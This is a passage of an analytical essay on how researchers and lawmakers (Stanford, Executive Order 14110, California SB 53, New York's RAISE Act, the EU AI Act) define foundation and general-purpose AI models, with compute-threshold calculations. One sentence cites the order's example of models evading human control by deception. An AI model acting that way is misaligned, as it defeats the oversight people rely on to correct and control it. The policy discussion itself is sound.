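The table applies the Stanford wording and the two mathematical accounts to five models. The multi-task model predicts a fixed list of outcomes from hospital records, and the untrained network is a copy of GPT-3 with random parameters. Yuan's revised paper builds a category from a model's internal representations, so the last column records whether each model gives rise to such a category. "Inferred" marks verdicts that follow from an account but are not stated in it.

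| Model | Bommasani and colleagues | McDermott and colleagues | Yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yes | Set aside, as people normally use it | Yes (inferred) |
| GPT-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP | Yes | Yes, if the task is a list of category names (inferred) | Yes, as a map between a text category and an image category |
| Fixed multi-task model | Depends on its data and on what else it can learn (inferred) | Yes, over its own list | Yes (inferred) |
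| Untrained network | No (inferred) | Yes (inferred) | Yes |

BERT and the multi-task model qualify in the last column because Yuan's construction for contrastive models needs only vectors, which both models provide. The untrained GPT-3 meets McDermott and colleagues' definition because it accepts the same prompts as the trained one and produces probabilities for the possible answers, even if those probabilities are useless.

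The two accounts therefore give different results for BERT, the first model on the Stanford list. They give the same result for the untrained network, but it conflicts with both the Stanford wording and ordinary usage.

This comparison is somewhat unfair, because neither account is meant to cover everything that people call a foundation model. McDermott and colleagues limit their definition to models that need no further training. Yuan describes the class informally, as models trained on a large unlabelled dataset and then applied to other tasks with frozen parameters, and builds the mathematics on that description. The two accounts cover different things, so they don't contradict each other, and the third premise should instead say that neither account both includes BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP and excludes a network with random parameters. That is enough to explain why neither has become the general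 definition.

A condition on performance would exclude random parameters. In *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning*, Stefano Woerner and two colleagues propose one for learning algorithms, though they do not present it as a definition of foundation models. They define the learning curve of an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ on a task $T$ as

$$\alpha_T(\mathcal{A}, n) = \mathbb{E}_{S \sim p_T^n}\left[R_T(\mathcal{A}(S)) - R_T^*\right]$$

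Here $S$ is a set of $n$ labelled examples, $R_T(\mathcal{A}(S))$ is the expected error after learning from them, and $R_T^*$ is the lowest error possible. The algorithm is valid for the task if the curve never rises as $n$ grows and eventually falls below any positive number. It is universally valid for a distribution of tasks if it is valid for every task in the distribution.

GPT-3 with random parameters would fail this condition. Strictly, the trained GPT-3 would also fail it on any task that takes more examples to master than fit in a prompt. But a program that memorises its examples and guesses on all other inputs would pass on every task with a finite number of possible inputs and one right answer to each, because with enough examples it will have seen nearly all the inputs that matter. A limit on the number of examples would exclude this program, but somebody would have to choose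 the limit.

### Theorems without a definition

Theorists can prove much about pretraining without deciding which models are foundation models. *Task-Robust Pre-Training for Worst-Case Downstream Adaptation* (2023) uses $\theta_{\text{foundation}}$ for the pretrained parameters from which training on each downstream task starts. Each task then needs some number of labelled examples to get within $\epsilon$ of the best result with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the aim is to find pretrained parameters that keep this number low even for the worst task.

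Suppose one set of pretrained parameters needs 100 examples for one task and 900 for another, while a second set needs 550 for each. The first is better on average (500 against 550), but the second is better in the worst case. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the parameters came from broad data, and it would work equally well for a small network pretrained on a few kinds of picture. The same is true of the analysis in the Stanford report's theory chapter.

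McDermott and colleagues argue that a definition would allow a "more comprehensive theoretical understanding", and they prove results about every model that meets their definition, such as a comparison with the best single-task model and a conflict between standards of fairness across tasks. But these results depend very little on what is special about foundation models. McDermott and colleagues note that the fairness result applies to multi-task evaluation more broadly.

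A definition matters most when someone wants to prove that no member of a class can do a certain thing. Someone can show that a problem is solvable by producing a method that solves it, but to show that no such method exists, they must specify what counts as a method. A theorem that was true of all foundation models and false of other pretrained models would similarly require a definition of "foundation model". Neither McDermott and colleagues nor Yuan offers such a theorem.

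### Prestige

Choi and colleagues find it natural that researchers want to associate their models with the success of language and image models. This judgement about motives is plausible. Baxter and Germani add that the name of a well-known model can serve as an informal keyword for a paper, and that researchers may choose a popular new model to improve their chances of an influential publication. In their experience, most foundation models are pretrained at a single centre on a single dataset, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of broad data.

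Their evidence for the effect of prestige is limited. They reasoned about why a researcher might value something but did not survey researchers, and they were explaining the choice of a model, not of a label. They also conclude that the wish to publish can steer researchers away from foundation models, because designing their own architecture counts as novel.

Prestige is probably not the original cause of the vagueness, because some prestigious terms, such as "proof" in mathematics, have strict meanings. A mathematician gains prestige by proving a famous conjecture, but colleagues check the proof and reject it if it fails. People benefit from using a prestigious term loosely only where nobody can check, so prestige does more to explain why the vagueness persists than how it arose. It can also lead people to suspect that a proposed definition serves the interests of its proposers. Choi and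 colleagues drew up a scorecard that only their own framework fully satisfies, which gives others a reason to hesitate whatever the merits of the criteria.

### The comparison with computability

In the early 1930s, "effectively calculable" was also an informal term. It meant, roughly, that a person could work out the answer with pencil and paper by following fixed instructions. Mathematicians wanted an exact definition, partly to find out whether any such method could decide which statements of formal logic are provable. Alonzo Church proposed one based on a notation for functions, which Kurt Gödel at first called "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Gödel, with a contribution from Jacques Herbrand, defined a class called the general recursive functions, and Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Mathematicians then proved that all three definitions define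 the same functions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives a common version of the thesis, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. Nobody can prove this in the ordinary way, because "effective computation" is an informal idea. But definitions that started from very different ideas agree, which is good evidence for the thesis because they would be unlikely to agree by accident.

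Something similar is unlikely to happen soon with foundation models. The formal accounts also start from different ideas, but they define different classes of models. Computability is also easier to formalise than adaptability because it ignores limits on time and memory. A machine with two tapes may be faster than a machine with one, but it computes the same functions. Adaptability means little without limits on data and computation, so a useful definition has to include them, and which models qualify then depends on exactly where those limits are set.

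Researchers could probably agree more easily on a measure of generality than on which models count as foundation models. Solomonoff induction, proposed in 1964, is an ideal predictor that combines the forecasts of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Ebtekar and colleagues describe it as competitive with every computable predictor, up to a constant that can be large when the comparison is with a specialised predictor that has background information. No computer can run it, but researchers could in principle grade real models by how closely they approach it.

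A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so any set of weights can be presented as a preference for simplicity by choosing a suitable language. For example, a task gets a weight of 1/8 in a language that assigns it a 3-bit code, and 1/1,024 in one that assigns it a 10-bit code.

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring simplicity relative to everything the predictor can already access. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a reader who has memorised the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet" to retrieve it. The researchers prove that another predictor can beat this version of the ideal only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. However, people with different starting information could still rank models differently. The standard also measures how far a model is from the ideal without setting a threshold for what counts as a foundation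 model.

Researchers can also work without a formal definition of a central term. Computer science has managed well without a generally accepted formal definition of "algorithm", although the definitions of the 1930s settled which functions are computable.

### Whether researchers need a definition

McDermott and colleagues expect a formal definition to reduce ambiguity and help people build foundation models in new fields. Choi and colleagues want authors and reviewers to have a shared basis for judging claims. Woerner and colleagues have a similar complaint about related terms, which may lead readers to expect too much of a method. They found "universal" applied to a method that accepts only inputs of a fixed dimension, and "general-purpose" applied to one that its developers had tested on only one kind of data.

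This argument supports exact claims more strongly than it supports an exact label. A developer who states the tasks, the adaptation budget and the scores has removed most of the ambiguity, whether or not the model is called a foundation model. Choi and colleagues are less attached to a single definition than their title suggests. They invite alternatives and ask mainly that each be rigorous.

The loose term may also do no harm among specialists. "Deep learning" has no agreed minimum number of layers, and this rarely causes trouble because papers describe their networks. A loose term does cause problems when researchers have to count foundation models, as the effect of AlexNet on Trišović and colleagues' figures shows. It also causes problems for people who have little besides the label to go on, such as a hospital manager reading a sales brochure.

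A third option is to measure how general a model is instead of defining a class. Baxter and Germani already treat the use of foundation models as a continuous spectrum, because the more heavily researchers adapt a model, the less of the original remains. The models themselves could also be placed on a spectrum. A learning curve averaged over a distribution of tasks gives the expected excess error after $n$ examples, and Woerner and colleagues explain that researchers can estimate this curve by testing an algorithm on many small samples. Their own model, trained only on images, could classify text and audio from a few examples, and they claim "substantial advances towards practical universality" rather than universality itself.

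This is probably the best of the three options for research. A developer could report results with no examples, ten examples and 1,000, and users could look up the figure closest to their own situation. Nobody would have to agree on a cut-off, but someone would still have to choose the tasks, and two models' curves can cross, so one may be better with ten examples and the other with 1,000. Lawmakers do need a cut-off, because a legal duty either applies to a developer or does not.

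## Definitions in American and British policy

American lawmakers have added numerical thresholds to the Stanford wording, which has no cut-off of its own. They first used the number of parameters and later the number of operations used in training. California's law also considers the developer's revenue, and its thresholds limit its scope far more than the rest of its definition does.

### Dual-use foundation models

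President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with broad training data and tens of billions of parameters or more. Such a model would usually have learned by self-supervision, and it had to be "applicable across a wide range of contexts". The model also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts to make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception.

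The conditions on data and self-supervision come almost word for word from Stanford. The minimum parameter count gives a rough figure for "at scale". GPT-3 meets it with 175 billion parameters, while BERT and CLIP, both well under a billion, do not. "Applicable" replaces "can be adapted", and only the clause about dangerous tasks mentions adaptation. A model counted even if its developer released it with safeguards against misuse, so the definition depended on what the model could do rather than how the finished product behaved.

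Parameter count is a poor measure of ability. The Chinchilla study had already found that a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on more text, could beat one with 280 billion. The order's reporting duties relied on computation instead. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the duties applied to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ if the data were mainly biological sequences. The lower threshold makes sense if the aim is to catch dangerous models, but it doesn't measure generality, because it applied to models trained on unusually narrow data.

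The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the category to models whose parameters anyone can download, and found too little evidence of added risk to justify restricting them. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The $10^{26}$ figure remains in state law.

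In December 2023, Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which dropped "dual-use" from the term but kept the clause about dangerous tasks. A harmless model with many uses would therefore not have been a "foundation model" under the bill. The size condition was softer, saying only that a model would "generally" contain at least one billion parameters. In a rare attempt to quantify a model's role in the world, the bill's duties would have applied to companies whose model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

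Britain's Competition and Markets Authority used no numerical threshold in its definition. *AI Foundation Models: Initial Report* (2023) describes the models as trained on "vast amounts of data" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks and operations, wording that covers the amount of data but not its variety. The authority was reviewing how competition might develop, and its description imposed no duties, so the vague boundary did little harm.

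### The three conditions in SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California was the first state to enact a law specifically on the safety and transparency of frontier AI. The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. It defines a foundation model as an AI model that meets three conditions:

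1. The developer trained it on broad data.
2. It is "designed for generality of output".
3. People can adapt it to many different "distinctive tasks".

These conditions closely follow the European Parliament's 2023 text but omit the words "at scale". The table compares them with the Stanford wording and the other policy definitions.

| Text | Data | Self-supervision | Size | Range | Further condition |
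|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report | Broad | Usual | Scale usual, no figure | Adaptable to many downstream tasks | None |
| Executive Order 14110 | Broad | Usual | At least tens of billions of parameters | Applicable in many contexts | Good at dangerous tasks, or easily modified to be |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Broad | Usual | Usually at least one billion parameters | Applicable in many contexts | Good at dangerous tasks, or easily modified to be |
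| Competition and Markets Authority | Vast amounts | Not mentioned | No figure | Adaptable to many tasks and operations | None |
| SB 53 | Broad | Not mentioned | No figure for foundation models | Adaptable to many distinctive tasks | Designed for generality of output |

The Stanford definition has no counterpart to "designed for generality of output". Training data and adaptability are facts about a model, whereas design depends on what the developer was trying to make. A company might train a model on computer code, intending it only to write software, and later find that it also drafts good contracts. The model may be adaptable, but the company did not design it for generality. If a developer instead tries to build a general assistant and fails, the model still counts as designed for generality, and only the requirement of adaptability can exclude it.

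The reference to design fits poorly with the Stanford account of emergence, which holds that nobody built in these models' most striking abilities. On a strict reading, a developer who trained a network to predict text and was surprised by its range of abilities did not design that range. This matters less now than it did for GPT-3, because the companies that train the largest models openly aim for general ability.

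A condition about intention has the advantage that it can apply before training begins, which is what Anderljung and colleagues wanted from their test of broad data. But it also gives developers a reason to describe their aims narrowly. A court would probably examine the training data, internal plans and advertising rather than rely on a label such as "coding assistant", but SB 53 does not define "designed" or specify what would count as evidence.

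"Generality of output" is unclear too. TabPFN works on tables about almost any subject, but it always returns a prediction for one column. CLIP can sort pictures into any categories a user names, but it only produces matching scores. Both models fail this criterion if it refers to the form of the output, but they probably meet it if it refers to the subjects the output can be about. The ambiguity has had no practical effect on them, because both are far too small for SB 53 to regulate.

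### The compute and revenue tests

Almost all the duties in SB 53 apply only to a "frontier model", which is a foundation model trained with more than $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would reach this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was trained with about 1/320 of the threshold number of operations.

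At that scale, the three conditions rarely affect whether a model is covered. A system trained with $10^{26}$ operations only to forecast the weather or drive a car might not meet them, but companies that use this much computation have mostly used it to train general models. In AGORA's copy of the law, the definition matters at any size in one clause. This clause excludes from "catastrophic risk" the risk from information that the public can already get, in much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model". For example, a frontier model that repeats a library book's description of how to make a toxin creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. If the only other source is a small chatbot, the exclusion applies only when that chatbot is not a foundation model, regardless of its training compute.

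The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which the model is rewarded for good results) or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. For example, if a company pretrains a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and adds $3 \times 10^{25}$ of reinforcement learning, the total is $9 \times 10^{25}$ and the model is not yet a frontier model. If the company later improves it with another $2 \times 10^{25}$, the total rises to $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ and the new version is a frontier model.

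It is less clear whether to count failed experiments, or the computation used to run one model to generate training data for another, because the law does not mention them. A small model trained on a large model's answers may therefore stay below the threshold, although much of its ability comes from computation that nobody counts towards its total. The count also ignores numerical precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers appears to count the same as one on 16-bit numbers, although it uses fewer resources.

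A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to exceed the threshold. A company that starts a run planned for $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations is a frontier developer from the first day. A start-up that fine-tunes a downloaded model that already took $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations is not, even though the model may exceed the threshold, because the start-up itself has used only a tiny part of that total.

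Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A developer counts as a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments in their transparency reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their frontier models.

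Legislators narrowed the bill in its last weeks. The changes included raising the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and excluding foundation models below the compute threshold (California Assembly committee analysis, 2025). The earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required a large developer to explain how it tested for catastrophic risks "from its foundation models". Under that wording, a company with one very large model would probably have had to cover its smaller ones as well.

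### Kaplan's figures

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures relevant to the threshold in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Anthropic therefore seems to count operations much as the law does, although it is not clear whether it adds up successive versions of a model, as the law requires.

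Anthropic may still be covered by SB 53, because one frontier model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and "most" leaves room for several. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded the threshold, and perhaps Opus 5.5 too. Kaplan's statement also covers only released models, whereas the legal definition includes unreleased models and even training runs that have only begun. Anthropic had three unreleased models in the second half of 2026, each with a lower pretraining loss than the one before. Its revenue is far above $500 million, so if any of its models qualifies, the fuller set of duties applies.

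The figures do affect which models those duties cover. If a Claude model took $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, Anthropic could release it without the transparency report that SB 53 requires. Nor would it have to report a critical safety incident involving that model, since the law only encourages such reports for foundation models below the threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, so if the smaller model helped someone build a weapon, the harm would fall outside the definition, however serious. Anthropic does publish long safety reports on its models, but SB 53 would not require one for a model like this.

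The earlier wording would probably have closed this gap, because the company's largest model would have brought its other models under the law too. Legislators meant to exempt small companies and models behind the frontier, and they acknowledged in their findings that such models might one day need further legislation. They did not discuss a leading company's leading model that falls below the threshold because it was trained efficiently.

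Kaplan also expects that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding $10^{26}$ operations in a single run, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Such a developer could fall outside SB 53, whatever its revenue, but only if the total for each model also stayed within that limit. The law adds up the training behind each model, so several runs of $4 \times 10^{25}$ operations on the same model would exceed the threshold.

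### New York, Illinois and the federal government

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 did not define "foundation model". It covered any AI model that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and over $100 million of computation to train, even if the model was built for a single task such as chess. It also covered models that learned from a frontier model's outputs, if this took more than $5 million of computation, a case that SB 53 leaves open. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. 机器之心 lists it with SB 53 among the laws that use $10^{26}$ operations to identify frontier models. Illinois has since enacted its own law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

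The federal government has moved away from defining models by the Stanford wording or by compute. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created the category of "covered frontier model". According to the Congressional Research Service, the order did not define the term. It gave agencies until August 1 to develop classified tests, under which a model qualifies by its ability to carry out cyber operations. Companies take part voluntarily. Broad training data and adaptability are not criteria, so a narrow hacking tool could in principle qualify while a general assistant did not. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill on testing and transparency for frontier models, was still a discussion draft in July 2026.

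An earlier order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a group in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in November 2026 California was still working out how to apply SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists which companies the law should cover among the remaining choices.

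### Compute as a proxy threshold

SB 53 uses compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. An auditor can also check how much computation a company buys from evidence such as its chips and electricity bills. For several years, more computation also tended to produce a more capable model.

This last connection is weakening. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If a new method trains an equally good model with a third of the computation, a model that would have needed $2.4 \times 10^{26}$ operations needs only $8 \times 10^{25}$, and it drops out of the frontier class with its abilities unchanged. In *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (October 2025), the law firm Orrick warned of the opposite problem, that more models could cross the threshold as computing improved and the law might gradually reach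 more developers than its drafters intended. Both could happen at once, so that the threshold captures some unremarkable models and misses some of the best.

Outsiders also have trouble measuring compute. Nesov first guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, but now thinks several of them took fewer than $10^{26}$. An error of that size would give the wrong answer about whether SB 53 applied.

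The simplest fix is to lower the compute threshold. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of $10^{25}$ for large developers. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that the European Union already uses this figure for its stricter duties. A lower threshold would have little effect on small companies, because the revenue test would still spare them from the heaviest requirements. But it would help only temporarily if algorithms keep improving at anything like the recent rate.

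Another option is pretraining loss, which reflects better algorithms as well as more computation. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing voluntary limits on it. Kaplan objects that it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902), so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though o3 scored higher on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests (149 against 137).

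Direct tests of a model's abilities come closest to measuring what legislators care about, but the results arrive only after training, and a company might make its model do badly on purpose. Legislators would probably do best to use compute or revenue to determine early which companies must submit to testing, then use the test results to determine which further duties apply. SB 53 already does part of this by requiring large frontier developers to assess their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Its weakness is that the requirement covers only models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations.

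California has a procedure for revising the numbers. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider whether developers can tell early that they are covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department accepted public comments only until June 1, 2026, six months before Kaplan published the figures. The review does not cover "foundation model", so that term's three conditions will stay the same unless the legislature changes them on its own initiative.

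Newsom has meanwhile proposed broader rules. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations, published on November 18, for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The recommendations are not yet law. If the baseline applied to every company, a model trained with just under $10^{26}$ operations would no longer escape regulation entirely, and legislators would need the threshold only to decide which companies should do more.

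## The European Union's general-purpose AI model

California's law imposes almost no duties below $10^{26}$ operations, so the exact meaning of "foundation model" rarely matters there. Many more developers need to know whether their model is a "general-purpose AI model" under the European Union's AI Act, because the European Commission's usual test for that category starts at $10^{23}$ operations, a thousand times lower. A company that puts such a model on the European market must normally document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

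### From "foundation model" to "general-purpose AI model"

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, four months before the Stanford report appeared, and its draft dealt with applications of AI, not the models behind them. The public launch of ChatGPT in 2022 only partly explains the later change, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, attributes the change to it. The Council of the European Union, which represents national governments, had been discussing "general purpose AI systems" since 2021 and adopted a definition of them six days after the launch. The definition covered systems that their providers intended for generally applicable functions, such as speech recognition, translation or answering questions.

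In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed rules for a further category, the "foundation model". It defined this as a model "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to many "distinctive tasks" and that its developers designed for "generality of output". The conditions on data and adaptability come from Stanford's older wording, which makes scale a requirement. The final Act, passed in 2024, drops the term "foundation model" and regulates "general-purpose AI models".

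The final definition appears to be a compromise between the two texts. The term "general-purpose" and the idea that a model can be built into many other systems come from the Council, while the focus on models and the phrase "at scale" come from the Parliament. Recitals 98 and 99, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, also keep the Parliament's odd expression "distinctive tasks", although the definition uses "distinct tasks". This account is inferred from the wording, since the Act does not explain the change of name.

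The Stanford group rejected the term "general-purpose model" because it does not convey the need for adaptation. The term suits the AI Act better because the Act's definition does not mention adaptation.

### Article 3(63) and the Stanford wording

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition applies regardless of how the developer places the model on the market. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

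| | Stanford, 2021 | European Parliament, 2023 | AI Act, Article 3(63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Broad | Broad, at scale | Large amount, as an example |
| Self-supervision | Usual | Not mentioned | At scale, as an example |
| Generality | No separate condition | Designed for generality of output | Displays significant generality |
| Tasks | Adaptable to a wide range | Adaptable to a wide range | Competent at a wide range |
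| Use in other products | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Can be integrated into a variety of systems |

The Act's definition mentions training only in a clause that begins "including where", so a large amount of data and self-supervision are examples rather than requirements. Recital 97 adds unsupervised and reinforcement learning as other typical methods. Unlike the Stanford wording, the definition does not mention broad data, so a model that acquired wide abilities from narrow data would qualify.

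The Act's definition depends on the generality a model "displays", whereas the Parliament's wording, which SB 53 also uses, was "designed for generality". A developer therefore cannot avoid the Act's definition by describing its aims for a model narrowly.

The change from adaptability to competence has the largest effect. Compared with the adaptability formula, the definition adds a quality threshold, "competently", without giving its value, and omits the adaptation budget. It does not specify whether a model is "capable" of a task that it can do only after fine-tuning.

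"Significant generality" has no definition either. Recital 97 names generality and competence at many tasks as the key characteristics of these models, but does not explain how the two differ. *General-purpose AI models*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains generality as being usable for various purposes. According to recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters that learn from a large amount of data by self-supervision at scale should count as general and competent, but the recital does not specify how much data is large. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example, because they can flexibly produce text, audio, images or video.

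A Commission question-and-answer page that IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced clarifies that a model that works only with text or only with images can be general enough if that medium is flexible. A model that its developer has fine-tuned to be especially good at one task can also qualify. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps to decide how much generality is significant.

### BERT under both definitions

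BERT easily meets the Stanford definition. Whether it counts as a general-purpose AI model under Article 3(63) depends on the meaning of "capable", because BERT does little besides fill in missing words until somebody fine-tunes it.

The strict reading, which counts only what a model can do without fine-tuning, fits the word "performing" better. The phrase about integration into downstream systems gives some support to the other reading, since companies often fine-tune a model before building it into a product. Bertuzzi also describes the rules as covering models that people can adapt to many uses, which is closer to Stanford's wording than to the Act's. Recital 98 does not settle the question, because the larger BERT, with 340 million parameters, is below the recital's size threshold, and the recital doesn't exclude models below it.

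### The Commission's compute test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the definition. The Commission considered a precise list of tasks and abilities unfeasible and wanted a test that small developers could apply easily, so it set an "indicative criterion". Under this criterion, a model's training compute must exceed $10^{23}$ FLOP, and it must be able to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text.

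Language gets this special treatment because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Compute is useful because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in one figure. The Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable one at present.

For ordinary language models, the guidelines use the familiar estimate of six operations per parameter per token. With $D$ training tokens, a model with one billion parameters reaches the threshold at

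$$D = \frac{10^{23}}{6 \times 10^9} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{13}$$

or about 17 trillion tokens. A model with seven billion parameters and two trillion tokens, the published figures for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2, requires

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{22}$$

and falls just below. It has seven times the number of parameters in recital 98, and most people would call two trillion tokens a large amount of data, so the recital and the test point in opposite directions.

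The same mismatch appears among the eight unnamed models, with roughly a billion parameters, on which the Commission based the threshold. One has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold. Another has only 600 million but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training compute of $1.3 \times 10^{23}$ floating-point operations exceeds the threshold.

Developers may estimate their compute with an error of up to 30%, so the true figure for the seven-billion-parameter model could be as high as $1.09 \times 10^{23}$, above the threshold. In borderline cases like this, the developer has to look at what the model can do.

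The guidelines also provide a second method, which works from hardware and so can handle CLIP:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

Here $N$ is the number of processors, $L$ the training time in seconds, $H$ each processor's peak speed and $U$ the share of that speed used. CLIP's largest transformer version took 12 days to train on 256 Nvidia V100 processors, each with a peak speed of about 125 trillion operations per second. If $U$ is 50%, the value the Commission assumes in its examples, the total is about $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Even at full speed, the total would be only $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

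| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Generates language, or images or video from text | Meets the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | Yes | Yes |
| CLIP | About $1.7 \times 10^{22}$ | No | No |
| BERT (larger version) | $5.3 \times 10^{20}$ or less | Not as people normally use it | No |

Only one of the three standard examples of a foundation model therefore passes.

### The earlier draft

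In April 2025, the Commission's AI Office opened a draft for comment, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which set the threshold ten times lower. A model that could generate text or images counted as general-purpose above $10^{22}$ FLOP unless there was evidence to the contrary. The seven-billion-parameter model would have been at eight times this threshold, and BERT would still have been well below it.

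The Commission explains the increase in a footnote to the final guidelines. Several of the draft's reference models had used less than $10^{23}$ FLOP, but academic groups and non-profit organisations had trained them purely for research. The Commission judged them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover and replaced them. This is reasonable because the duties are aimed at commercial suppliers. The increase also shows how much the threshold depends on the choice of examples, since no finding about generality had changed.

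The AI Office also changed how it treats computer code. In the draft, it thought a model trained only on code might fall outside the category because it could do only a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit that example and count code as text. A model that only writes software now meets the compute test if it is large enough, but its status under the definition depends on whether programming counts as one task or several.

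### Exceptions and worked cases

The definition takes precedence over the test, so a model that fails the test is still in the category if it has significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks competently. In exceptional cases, a model passes the test but is outside the category because it lacks one or both of these characteristics.

The guidelines apply this to several hypothetical models. The table gives the Commission's conclusions about those trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Each specialised model is assumed to be able to do only the job named.

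| Purpose of the model | Passes the test, according to the Commission | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Generating text, after training on varied text | Yes | Likely |
| Transcribing speech | Yes | No |
| Reading text aloud | Yes | No |
| Generating music from prompts that include lyrics | Yes | No |
| Generating sound effects, with some poor-quality speech | Yes | No |
| Sharpening images or filling in damaged parts | Yes | No |
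| Playing chess or video games | No | No |
| Modelling weather or physical systems | No | No |

In most of these cases, the test and the definition give different answers. The Commission presumably chose the examples to illustrate exceptions, so they do not show that the test is usually wrong. They do show that when the two conflict, the range of tasks a model can perform determines whether it counts as general-purpose. Generality makes no separate difference in any of the examples. The definition leaves out broad data, but the Commission treats the variety of the text model's training data as evidence of generality.

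The Commission's assessment of the image-repair model contains a mistake, although the model is outside the general-purpose category whether or not it passes the test. The final test covers models that generate images from text, and a model that sharpens a photograph starts from an image, so it should fail. Any model that generated images could pass the draft test, and the Commission seems to have kept the old reasoning after narrowing the rule.

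The row on weather shows that "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" do not mean the same thing. Researchers call the weather model Aurora and the equation solver Poseidon foundation models, but the Commission considers modelling weather or physical systems a narrow set of tasks. TabPFN is also unlikely to qualify as a general-purpose AI model, because it predicts values in tables and needed little computation.

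None of the examples is a small model that fails the test but still qualifies. This exception may become more important as training becomes more efficient. For the $10^{23}$ threshold, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the model's own parameters. A small model trained on a large model's answers could therefore stay below the threshold, as it could under SB 53. If it could do many tasks well, it should still count as general-purpose.

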